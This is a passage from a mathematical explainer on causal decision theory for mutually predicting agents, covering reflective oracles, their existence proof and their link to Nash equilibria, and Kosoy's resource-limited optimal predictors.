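# Joint predictors of causal counterfactuals for agents that decide simultaneously

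## The problem of agents that predict one another

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses by estimating a causal counterfactual for each possible action: what would happen if it took that action while everything the action does not cause stayed the same. For a single agent, this is an ordinary forecasting task. When several such agents act simultaneously, each agent's estimates depend on what the others will do, which in turn depends on the others' estimates.

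Joint predictors are programs that estimate causal counterfactuals for all the agents together, and that stay accurate even though each program forecasts a world containing the others. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) worked out the case of agents with unlimited computing power. Vanessa Kosoy considered agents with limited computing power in *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*.

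### Causal decision theory

In one formula, the agent picks an action

$$a^* \in \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\right]$$

Here $u$ is utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ is an intervention, which means that something outside the agent's deliberation sets the action to $a$. *Causal decision theories*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes an intervention in physical terms as taking the universe at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

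The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he should not study. He is holding fixed whether he passes, which his action affects. Suppose that studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9, that a pass is worth 10 to him, and that the effort of studying subtracts 2. Then $\mathrm{do}(\text{study})$ is worth $9 - 2 = 7$ and $\mathrm{do}(\text{not study})$ is worth 4. The intervention affects the exam result, because studying causes it, but not the question paper, which the examiner printed last week.

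An ordinary conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$, would also count the action as evidence about things it does not cause. Meek and Glymour, whose proposal *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* discusses, put the whole dispute between causal and evidential decision theory here: both sides can use one formula for expected utility, and they differ over whether the act counts as an intervention. Conditional on an intervention, a correlation that comes only from a common cause disappears. (Newcomb's problem and games between identical twins are the cases where this matters most.)

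Fallenstein and colleagues turn the idea into something a program can use. They write the world as a program $W$ that contains the agent's program $A$, then replace the agent's output with a slot. Running the world with $a$ in the slot gives $W_A(a)$, so the real world is $W_A(A())$, and the agent should maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(W_A(a))]$. In their example, the world pays \$20 if the agent takes action 0 and \$15 otherwise. The causal counterfactual of action 1 is \$15, even if the agent never takes action 1.

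When players in a game choose simultaneously, one player's action does not cause the others' choices. The counterfactual for that action therefore holds the others' behaviour fixed, whatever it is.

### Games and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual small example. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* uses a version in which the payoffs are years in prison. If both prisoners confess, they get 4 years each, and if both keep quiet, they get half a year each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 6 years.

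A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. The condition is

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. Mutual confession meets it, since a prisoner who switches to silence alone goes from 4 years to 6. Mutual silence does not, although both prisoners would prefer it, because either one can get rid of his half year by confessing.

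A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as choosing heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In some games, including the following one, every equilibrium is mixed. Row and Column each choose heads (H) or tails (T). Row wants to match Column and prefers matching on H, while Column wants to differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

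| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays H** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays T** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays H and $q$ the probability that Column plays H. The causal counterfactuals are

$$\mathbb{E}[u_R \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] = q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_R \mid \mathrm{do}(T)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

for Row, and

$$\mathbb{E}[u_C \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] = 1-p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_C \mid \mathrm{do}(T)] = p$$

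for Column. Row's two values are equal when $q = 1/3$. Suppose $q$ were larger. Then H would be strictly better for Row, so $p = 1$; Column's best reply to that is T, which makes $q = 0$ and contradicts the supposition. Suppose $q$ were smaller. Then Row would play T, Column would answer with H, and $q$ would be 1, another contradiction. So $q = 1/3$. Column is then mixing, which is a best reply only if its own two values are equal, and that gives $p = 1/2$. This is the only equilibrium: Row plays H half the time and Column plays H a third of the time.

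At that point Row expects 1/3 from either action and Column expects 1/2, so neither has any positive reason to randomise in the right proportion. A maximiser, meaning an agent that takes an action with the highest predicted utility, may break the tie however it likes, but the equilibrium holds only if both players break their ties at exactly the right rates.

The unequal payoffs make it possible to detect a predictor that answers "one half" to every question. In Matching Pennies, the ordinary version of this game, every win is worth the same and both players play H with probability one half in equilibrium, so this predictor would look perfect. Here, its answers would give Row's H a value of 1/2 and T a value of 1/4, so Row would always play H.

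### Agents inside the world they model

Nash's theorem guarantees that the equilibrium exists, but it does not show how Row, as an actual program, would find the number $q$. This question is most pressing for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, so that its world may contain copies and predictors of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the notion with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings.

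Classical game theory treats players as separate from their environment, which makes them more like Alexei. A game's description names each player explicitly and applies special rules to players, whereas in the real world, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it, players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds. They want Row to treat Column as another part of the environment that happens to compute something. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly criticizes standard reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward and treat their own policy as something outside the environment. To model others accurately, an agent has to account for the beliefs they are forming about it.

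### Simulation never ends

The obvious way for Row to predict Column's action is to run Column's program. Row can have access to that program because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, makes it possible to write two programs that each have access to the other's source code. Suppose Row runs Column's program and copies the answer, which is Row's best reply, while Column runs Row's program and returns the opposite. Row's first step starts Column, whose first step starts a fresh copy of Row, and so on, so neither computation ever returns an action.

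*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for rational players in general. It compares the loop to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by speculating about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the difficulty long before computer programs existed. In a passage quoted in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), he wrote of an endless chain of conjectures about conjectures that can be broken only by "an arbitrary act", never by an act of knowledge.

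More computing power does not help. Fallenstein and colleagues consider giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A machine with this device can predict an ordinary program, but its opponent also has the device, and a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one.

Cutting the simulation off at a fixed depth makes it stop, but the running game shows a drawback. Suppose both players play H at depth 0, and at depth $n$ each simulates the other at depth $n-1$ and plays the best reply.

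| Depth | Row predicts | Row plays | Column predicts | Column plays | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | T | Row's |
| 2 | T | T | H | T | Column's |
| 3 | T | T | T | H | Row's |
| 4 | H | H | T | H | Column's |

Depth 5 repeats depth 1, and the cycle continues indefinitely. At every depth exactly one of the two agents is mistaken, and what they play depends entirely on the cutoff. Choosing that cutoff is a modern form of Morgenstern's arbitrary act.

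### Correct deterministic predictions contradict each other

Simulation may just be a bad way to make predictions. Suppose instead that each agent predicts the other by a different method, that both agents are deterministic, and that both predictions are correct. The game has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome (Row, Column) | Payoffs | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | 1, 0 | Column, to T, for 1 |
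| H, T | 0, 1 | Row, to T, for 1/2 |
| T, T | 1/2, 0 | Column, to H, for 1 |
| T, H | 0, 1 | Row, to H, for 1 |

In each row of the table, at least one agent would gain by switching actions. An agent that knew the other's action and maximised its own payoff would have switched already, so none of the four outcomes can occur. The contradiction does not depend on how the agents got their predictions or how long they took.

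Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, isolates half of this mechanism. A deterministic box with a red and a green light could take in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flash the other one, so that no prediction fed to it would come true. Michael Scriven discussed a variant in the 1960s in which the device computes the prediction itself by simulating the predictor. Ismael observes that this version raises questions about who calculates faster. When the predictor has to hand over its prediction, speed is irrelevant, and the problem is that the prediction is among the causes of the behaviour it concerns. Column is such a box with respect to Row, and Row completes the loop by copying whatever it expects Column to do.

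Deterministic prediction works in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can predict that the other will confess, confess in response, and be right. In general, maximising agents whose deterministic predictions are correct play a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so deterministic prediction fails exactly in the games that have none. Rock-paper-scissors is another such game. Demski and Garrabrant point out that two players who both want to win can run into a version of the liar paradox there when they predict each other better than chance.

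The usual solution is to predict probabilities instead of actions. If Row predicts the probability $q = 1/3$ and Column predicts $p = 1/2$, both can be correct. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern applied this approach to Morgenstern's favourite illustration, in which Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and each must guess where the other will get off. As Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts, they put Holmes's chance of death at 48 per cent. But they solved the game for both men from outside it. Wyeth and colleagues object that assuming a Nash equilibrium does not explain why players who start out uncertain about each other should learn to play any particular one.

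### What a solution has to supply

A predictor for Row has to return a value for every action, including the ones Row does not take. Conditional probability cannot always supply these values. If Row is certain to play H, then $P(T) = 0$, and the probability of any outcome given T is $0/0$. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a basic obstacle for agents that know their own behaviour. The causal counterfactual is still defined in this case. Row's value for T is $(1-q)/2$ whatever Row does, because the world program can still be run with T in Row's slot.

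The values also have to be accurate when the other agents choose by using predictors of the same kind. Usually a stronger machine forecasts a weaker one, but two agents that predict each other cannot both be the stronger. Kosoy's definition includes this mutual prediction. One agent's predictor estimates the output of a function that evaluates the other players, who are running their own predictors. Small errors can matter in this setting. If Row's predictor estimates $q$ at 0.34, H looks better (0.34 against 0.33) and Row plays H for certain. If it estimates $q$ at 0.33, T looks better (0.335 against 0.33) and Row plays T for certain. A change of 0.01 in Row's estimate therefore moves the payoff that Column's predictor must forecast for H from 0 to 1.

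Finally, the existence of such predictors needs proof. In this game, the two agents cannot both be deterministic, maximise utility, and predict correctly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove existence for an idealised oracle that a program can query to learn whether another program's chance of returning 1 is above some threshold. The oracle may answer at random when the chance equals the threshold. Kosoy instead uses inexact predictors, which are resource-limited programs that no comparable program can outperform by more than a vanishing amount.

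## Exact mutual prediction with a randomising oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction between correct deterministic predictions by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. Their predictor is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult it. If Row and Column share such an oracle, each can predict the other exactly, and together they play the mixed equilibrium of their game.

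### What the oracle must answer

The programs are Turing machines with two extra instructions. They can flip a coin with any rational bias, and they can call the oracle $O$. A query is a pair $(M, t)$, where $M$ is a program and $t$ is a rational threshold between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $t$. The oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

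$$P(M = 1) > t \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,t) = 1 \text{ with certainty}$$

$$P(M = 0) > 1 - t \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,t) = 0 \text{ with certainty}$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle may randomise at any rate. For a program that always halts with output 0 or 1, neither condition applies only if its probability of outputting 1 is exactly $t$.

The oracle has more freedom with programs that may run forever. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The two conditions require the oracle to answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but allow any answer in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires a single crossover value for each program, here somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers 1 below that value and 0 above it, and may randomise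 only at the value itself. The crossover value in effect divides the 0.2 probability of never halting between the two outputs.

The oracle uses fresh randomness on each call, so a program that repeats a borderline question may get a different answer. An infinite table listing the probability of answering 1 for each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

$M$ can call the oracle without starting an endless simulation because a call looks up an entry in the table and flips a coin with that bias, without running another program. Once the table is fixed, every program has a definite output distribution, even one that queries the oracle about itself. Reflectivity then requires the entries to be correct about the behaviour they help to produce. Demski and Garrabrant describe ordinary oracles as a hierarchy in which each type of machine answers questions about the types below it but not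 about its own. A reflective oracle has only one level, so it is not obvious that any table can satisfy the definition.

### A program that contradicts its own forecast

The hardest case looks like a program $L$ that asks the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite:

$$L() = 1 - O(L, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$. If $x$ were below 1/2, $L$ would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, which would make $x$ equal to 1. If $x$ were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make $x$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $x = 1/2$. $L$ then outputs 1 half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must give this answer to $L$.

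The coin need not be fair. If $L$ asks about the threshold 1/3 instead, the argument gives $1 - x = 1/3$, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 2/3. The definition allows any probability at the threshold, but only 2/3 is consistent here.

Other programs can still find $L$'s probability to any precision by querying the oracle in a binary search, without running $L$. With the original threshold of 1/2, for example, the oracle must answer 1 to the query $(L, 0.49)$ and 0 to the query $(L, 0.51)$. But a program cannot tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly to one side, which it would need to know to produce a contradiction.

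### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to be right about every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They describe a candidate by two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The entry $\text{query}(M,t)$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(M,t)$, and $\text{eval}(M)$ is a proposed value for the probability that $M$ outputs 1. The two lists need not agree at the start.

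Let $A$ be the set of all such pairs of lists. It is convex, because the average of two pairs is another pair. It is also compact, because it is a product of closed intervals, with convergence defined entry by entry. The proof then defines a correspondence $f$, which is a map that sends each point of $A$ to a set of points. The set $f(\text{query}, \text{eval})$ contains every pair $(\text{query}', \text{eval}')$ that corrects the original by one step, according to these rules:

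- $\text{query}'(M,t)$ is 1 if $\text{eval}(M) > t$, 0 if $\text{eval}(M) < t$, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- $\text{eval}'(M)$ comes from advancing $M$ by one step. If $M$ halts with output 0 or 1, the value is that output. If $M$ makes an ordinary computing step, the value is $\text{eval}$ of the state it reaches. If $M$ flips a coin or calls the oracle, the value is the weighted average of $\text{eval}$ over the two states it might reach. The weights are the coin's bias or the relevant entry of $\text{query}$.

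A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set of corrections. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point when the underlying set is compact and convex, each set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex, and $f$ has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit of the pairs. Since $A$ has infinitely many dimensions, the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem.

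The program $L$ shows why the oracle's freedom at the threshold matters. The correct answer to $L$'s query is 1 when $x$ is below 1/2 and 0 when $x$ is above 1/2. A fixed point is a value of $x$ that equals the correct answer, and none exists if the answer jumps directly from 1 to 0. If every value from 0 to 1 is acceptable at $x = 1/2$, a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph and crosses the diagonal there, which gives a fixed point.

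We still have to check that a fixed point is a reflective oracle. Induction on running time shows that $\text{eval}(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. These bounds and the rule for $\text{query}'$ imply both conditions in the definition. The theorem also lets us prescribe any answers, right or wrong, to any set of queries and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others.

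This argument gives no method for finding the table. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) replaced the argument with a search whose output converges to a reflective oracle, although no reflective oracle is computable.

Fallenstein and colleagues have a more elementary construction for finite sets of queries whose programs make a bounded number of oracle calls and ask only about queries in the set. It turns the queries into a game with one player for each query $(M,t)$. The player's probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. Playing 0 gives a payoff of $t$, and playing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that $M$ outputs 1. In equilibrium, each player maximises its expected payoff, so the oracle answers every query in the set correctly.

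A difficulty arises when $M$ queries the oracle about itself. If the payoff for $L$'s query depended on the player's own action, the payoff would be 0 for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0, so the player would always play 0, which is the wrong answer. The construction therefore adds a copy of the player and computes the player's payoff from the copy's action. An auxiliary player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy, with payoffs that force the copy to use the original player's probabilities. The expected payoff for playing 1 is then $1 - x$, and the only equilibrium is $x = 1/2$. For $n$ queries and at most $B$ calls per program, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, so the game for $L$ has three. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can solve it.

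### One query per decision

An agent could estimate the utility of each action by binary search, but a single query is enough to choose between two actions. Suppose the actions are H and T, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program $E$ that runs the world with H in the agent's slot to get a utility $u(H)$, runs it with T to get $u(T)$, and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(H) - u(T) + 1}{2}$$

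Averaging over any randomness in the world gives

$$P(E = 1) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[u \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \mathrm{do}(T)]}{2}$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when H has the higher causal expected utility. The agent calls $O(E, 1/2)$, plays H if the answer is 1, and plays T if the answer is 0. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this agent is a maximiser if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query $(E, 1/2)$. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent may take either action.

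$E$ runs a world that may contain other agents, but this doesn't lead to endless simulation because the agent never runs $E$. It gives $E$'s code to the oracle, receives one bit, and halts. If $E$ does run, any agent inside its world also makes one oracle call and halts. An agent with more than two actions compares the first pair, then compares the winner with the next action, and so on.

### Row and Column with a shared oracle

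Write $E_R$ and $E_C$ for the programs that Row and Column submit, and keep $p$ and $q$ for their probabilities of playing H. When Column plays H, Row gets 1 from H and 0 from T, so $E_R$ outputs 1 for certain. When Column plays T, Row gets 0 from H and 1/2 from T, so $E_R$ outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Altogether,

$$P(E_R = 1) = q + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}q$$

Column gains 1 by differing from Row, so $E_C$ outputs 1 when Row plays T and 0 when Row plays H:

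$$P(E_C = 1) = 1 - p$$

Each agent plays whatever the oracle answers, so $p$ and $q$ are also the oracle's probabilities of answering 1 to the two queries. $P(E_R = 1)$ is above the threshold exactly when $q > 1/3$, and $P(E_C = 1)$ is above it exactly when $p < 1/2$. Reflectivity therefore imposes the same best-reply conditions as the Nash equilibrium, and only $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1/3$ satisfy them.

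This also explains how maximisers could break ties at the right rates without an incentive to do so. The oracle supplies the randomness, so Row and Column do not flip coins of their own. Column's query fixes the rate for Row. If the oracle answered Row's query with any probability other than 1/2, Column would no longer be indifferent, $q$ would become 0 or 1, and the answer to Row's query would be wrong.

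### Oracles and Nash equilibria

The same match between oracles and equilibria holds for any finite number of players with two actions each. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. The agents therefore play an equilibrium under every reflective oracle, and any equilibrium can arise this way. If the equilibrium's probabilities are prescribed as the answers to the agents' queries, the existence theorem guarantees that the rest of the table can be filled in to make the oracle reflective. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess, so they confess under every reflective oracle.

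This gives Fallenstein and colleagues the foundation for game theory that they wanted. Row reasons using one oracle call and a world program that includes Column. Equilibrium follows from causal decision theory and the oracle's accuracy, so it need not be assumed separately.

They compare their condition to self-ratification, which the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss as a justification for mixed equilibria. An action self-ratifies if it still has the highest causal expected utility after the agent updates on choosing it. If Row and Column predict each other accurately, Row's choice of either action is evidence that Column has foreseen it and will respond in a way that makes the other action better for Row, so neither pure action self-ratifies.

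A mixed strategy can ratify itself. If Row plays H with probability 1/2 and Column plays H with probability 1/3, Row has no reason to change. But Row's mixture makes Column indifferent, so Row cannot work out what Column will do from that mixture alone. If Column also played H half the time, Row would strictly prefer H and would not be willing to randomise. Row's strategy therefore ratifies itself only if Row also has the right expectation about how Column breaks ties. The reflective oracle provides this expectation because its definition constrains both agents' probabilities together.

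### More than one reflective oracle

Now consider a program $S$ that asks about its own output and returns the answer unchanged:

$$S() = O(S, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, $S$ outputs 1 with probability $x$. If $x$ is above 1/2, it must be 1, and if it is below 1/2, it must be 0. The value 1/2 is also consistent, because it puts $S$ exactly on the threshold. Reflective oracles can therefore have $x = 0$, $x = 1/2$ or $x = 1$, but no other value. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses this program to show that the set of reflective oracles is not convex. Averaging an oracle that has $x = 0$ with one that has $x = 1/2$ gives $x = 1/4$, which is not allowed, although averaging $x = 0$ with $x = 1$ can give an acceptable value for $S$.

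A related problem is that a small change to a program can force a jump in the oracle. Suppose a program returns the oracle's answer about itself at threshold 1/2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise flips a coin that gives 1 with probability $c$. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the program outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{3}x$. Only $x = 0$ is consistent for $c$ below 1/4, and only $x = 1$ for $c$ above 3/4. Between these values, both are consistent, as is $x = \tfrac{3}{2} - 2c$, which falls as $c$ rises. Any rule that picks one oracle for each $c$ must therefore jump somewhere. This makes it hard to analyse how an agent's choice of policy affects the oracle's answers.

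In games, the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Under one reflective oracle both drive on the left, under another both drive on the right, and under a third each chooses at random. Each oracle is accurate about agents that use it. If one driver consults the "left" oracle and the other consults the "right" oracle, they crash, and each has predicted the other wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for subagents within one mind.

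*Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing an oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. In its example, two prisoners each keep quiet with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the Pareto optimal choice is for both to keep quiet for certain. Applied to all programs at once, the criterion would rule nothing out, because every program with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one. The proposal therefore ignores any third party that the prisoners' programs do not refer to. It selects only among consistent outcomes, so it does not make maximisers keep quiet in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

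Another approach replaces the oracle with a correlated version, which draws all its answers together from one distribution, so that answers to different queries can depend on each other. Each answer must be correct about that distribution conditioned on the answer itself. These distributions do form a convex set, and agents that use them play correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. In this construction, a query cannot depend on the distribution of its own answer, which excludes programs like $L$.

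### What the idealisation hides

A reflective oracle answers in one step, however long the program would take to run, so agents that use it have unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant count this as a major limitation. Such agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of their beliefs. They may be uncertain about which world they are in, but never about what a given world program implies. A real agent can have Column's full source code and still not know what Column will do, because it has not had time to work it out.

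The oracle is also perfectly precise. If $q$ were 0.3334, $E_R$ would output 1 with probability 0.50005, and the oracle's answer would have to make Row play H with certainty. A program would need an enormous number of random samples to distinguish this probability from 1/2. At the equilibrium, no finite sample could confirm that the two actions are exactly equally good.

Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power and present the oracle as a tractable first approximation. They argue that it could help to separate problems caused by limited computation from those caused by an agent being part of its environment. With the oracle, Row and Column can forecast each other's probabilities exactly and still maximise utility, so mutual prediction is not inherently contradictory. Demski and Garrabrant also defend models that nobody could run, but warn that a feature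 that makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike what it is supposed to explain. Exact ties are such a feature in mutual prediction, because the mixed equilibrium depends on them and a program with limited time cannot detect them. Kosoy's optimal predictor systems do not require exact answers.

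## What makes a resource-limited predictor optimal

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces the idea with a bet. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You cannot factor it in your head, but you know that about $1/\ln n$ of the numbers near $n$ are prime, which here is roughly 0.06. The number is also odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. Half of all numbers are even, so excluding them doubles the chance of a prime. Excluding multiples of 3 and of 5 multiplies it by 3/2 and 5/4:

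$$0.06 \times 2 \times \tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{4} \approx 22\%$$

Your chance of winning is about 22%, or nearer 24% without the rounding to 0.06. The bet is well worth taking at these odds, so you accept. You lose, because $7614829 = 271 \times 28099$.

Whether a number is prime depends only on the number, so ordinary probability theory allows only the probabilities 0 and 1. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's work, classifies this question under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of information a reasoner already has.

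The estimate of 22% was good because roughly 22% of the numbers of this size that pass the same tests are prime. This number alone cannot show that, since 0% would have been a better estimate for it. Kosoy's definition is therefore based on a predictor's average accuracy over many questions, compared with that of other predictors with similar resources.

### Estimation problems and optimal predictors

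A distributional estimation problem is a pair $(\mathcal{D}, f)$. $\mathcal{D}$ is a family of probability distributions $\mathcal{D}^K$ over binary strings, one for each value of $K$, where $K$ is one or more whole-number parameters. The strings encode questions, and $f$ gives the correct answer to each as a real number within fixed bounds. If the questions are yes-or-no, $f$ is 1 or 0, and an estimate of $f$ is a probability. Larger values of $K$ can represent harder questions or more computing power.

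Earlier researchers tried to assign probabilities to every sentence of a formal logic, such as "there are no odd perfect numbers". Nobody knows how long a bet on that sentence would take to settle, or whether anyone could ever settle it. A bet on the licence plate settles in a predictable time, and Kosoy argues that the case for assigning a probability is much clearer there.

The definition comes from a simpler case, in which a reasoner sees only a summary $m(x)$ of the question $x$. The conditional expectation of $f$ given $m(x)$ has the smallest mean squared error of all estimates that depend only on the summary. For the licence plate, the summary is the rough size of the number and whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the conditional expectation is the share of primes among numbers with the same summary. Kosoy also minimises the mean squared error, but over predictors that see all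 of $x$ and have only limited time to compute an answer.

A predictor $P$ is optimal for $(\mathcal{D}, f)$ if, for every efficient rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}^K}\left[(P(x) - f(x))^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}^K}\left[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\right] + \varepsilon(K)$$

where $\varepsilon(K)$ is asymptotically small. The error $\varepsilon$ may depend on $Q$. Kosoy's paper calls such a $P$ an optimal polynomial-time estimator, and the forum posts that apply the idea to agents call it an optimal predictor, the term used from here on.

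An optimal predictor can still be very inaccurate. An example from cryptography uses a one-way function $g$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Two strings $x$ and $y$ of $k$ bits each are chosen at random, and the predictor is given only $g(x)$ and $y$. It has to predict whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. If $g$ never maps two strings to the same value, $g(x)$ determines $x$ and therefore the answer. But a theorem of Goldreich and Levin shows that no efficient algorithm can guess the answer with probability noticeably above 1/2.

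It follows that the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is optimal, although its squared error is 1/4 on every question. Suppose a rival had a mean squared error of $1/4 - \delta$. Someone could flip a coin with the rival's output as its bias and guess accordingly, and the guess would be right with probability at least $1/2 + \delta$. The theorem therefore forces $\delta$ to be negligible. (The example assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.)

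Strictly speaking, the licence-plate bet does not fit the definition. Polynomial-time algorithms can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal predictor for primality would have almost no error. Kosoy suggests that a tighter limit on computation could make the example fit.

### Why the score is squared error

A causal counterfactual is an expected value. In the game from the first section, H is worth 1/3 to Row in equilibrium, although any one play of H pays either 1 or 0. The score therefore has to reward a predictor for reporting the mean. If a quantity $X$ has mean $\mu$, an estimate $a$ has expected squared error

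$$\mathbb{E}[(a - X)^2] = (a - \mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X)$$

The variance does not depend on $a$, so the best estimate is $a = \mu$. The median minimizes expected absolute error instead, so a predictor trained on absolute error would estimate Row's value for H as 0, because H yields 0 two times out of three.

Squared error is proper for expected values, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score. Kosoy describes it as the only scoring rule with this property in general, but a logarithmic score can also be proper for the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. Squared error is the only such rule, up to scale, that depends just on the difference between the estimate and the outcome. It also keeps the penalty for overconfidence finite. An optimal predictor may occasionally output exactly 1 when the answer is 0, which adds a penalty of 1 under squared error but an infinite penalty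 under a logarithmic score. Kosoy mentions the logarithmic score but doesn't pursue it because it brings other difficulties.

### No efficient test finds a pattern in the errors

Optimality has a second form that is often easier to use. Call $P$ orthogonal if, for every efficient test function $S$ with bounded values,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x) - f(x))\, S(x, P(x))\right]\right| \le \varepsilon(K)$$

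The test function $S$ takes the question and the prediction as input, but not the answer. The condition means that no efficient procedure can find a pattern in the errors. For example, if $S$ always equals 1, the overestimates and underestimates must cancel. If $S$ equals 1 on some easily recognised set of questions and 0 elsewhere, they must cancel within that set.

Consider a predictor that gives 22% to every number of the right size that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and assume for simplicity that exactly 22% of them are prime. Let $S$ be 1 on multiples of 7 and 0 elsewhere. One in seven of these numbers is a multiple of 7, and none of those is prime, so the expectation is $0.22/7$, or about 0.03. If the time limit allows testing for divisibility by 7, the predictor is not optimal. A better one gives 0 to multiples of 7 and about 26% to the rest, which lowers the mean squared error from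 0.172 to 0.164.

The name comes from geometry. We can treat functions on the set of questions as vectors, with $\mathbb{E}[fg]$ as the inner product of $f$ and $g$, and the efficient predictors as a flat surface. An optimal predictor for $f$ is the point on the surface nearest to $f$, and the line from that point to $f$ is perpendicular to the surface. This picture is only approximate, but the proof follows it.

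Suppose $P$ is optimal, and let $S$ be an efficient test function. For any small number $t$, the predictor $P - tS$ is also efficient, so $P$ must do almost as well as it does. Expanding the squares gives

$$2t\,\mathbb{E}[(P - f)S] \le t^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] + \varepsilon$$

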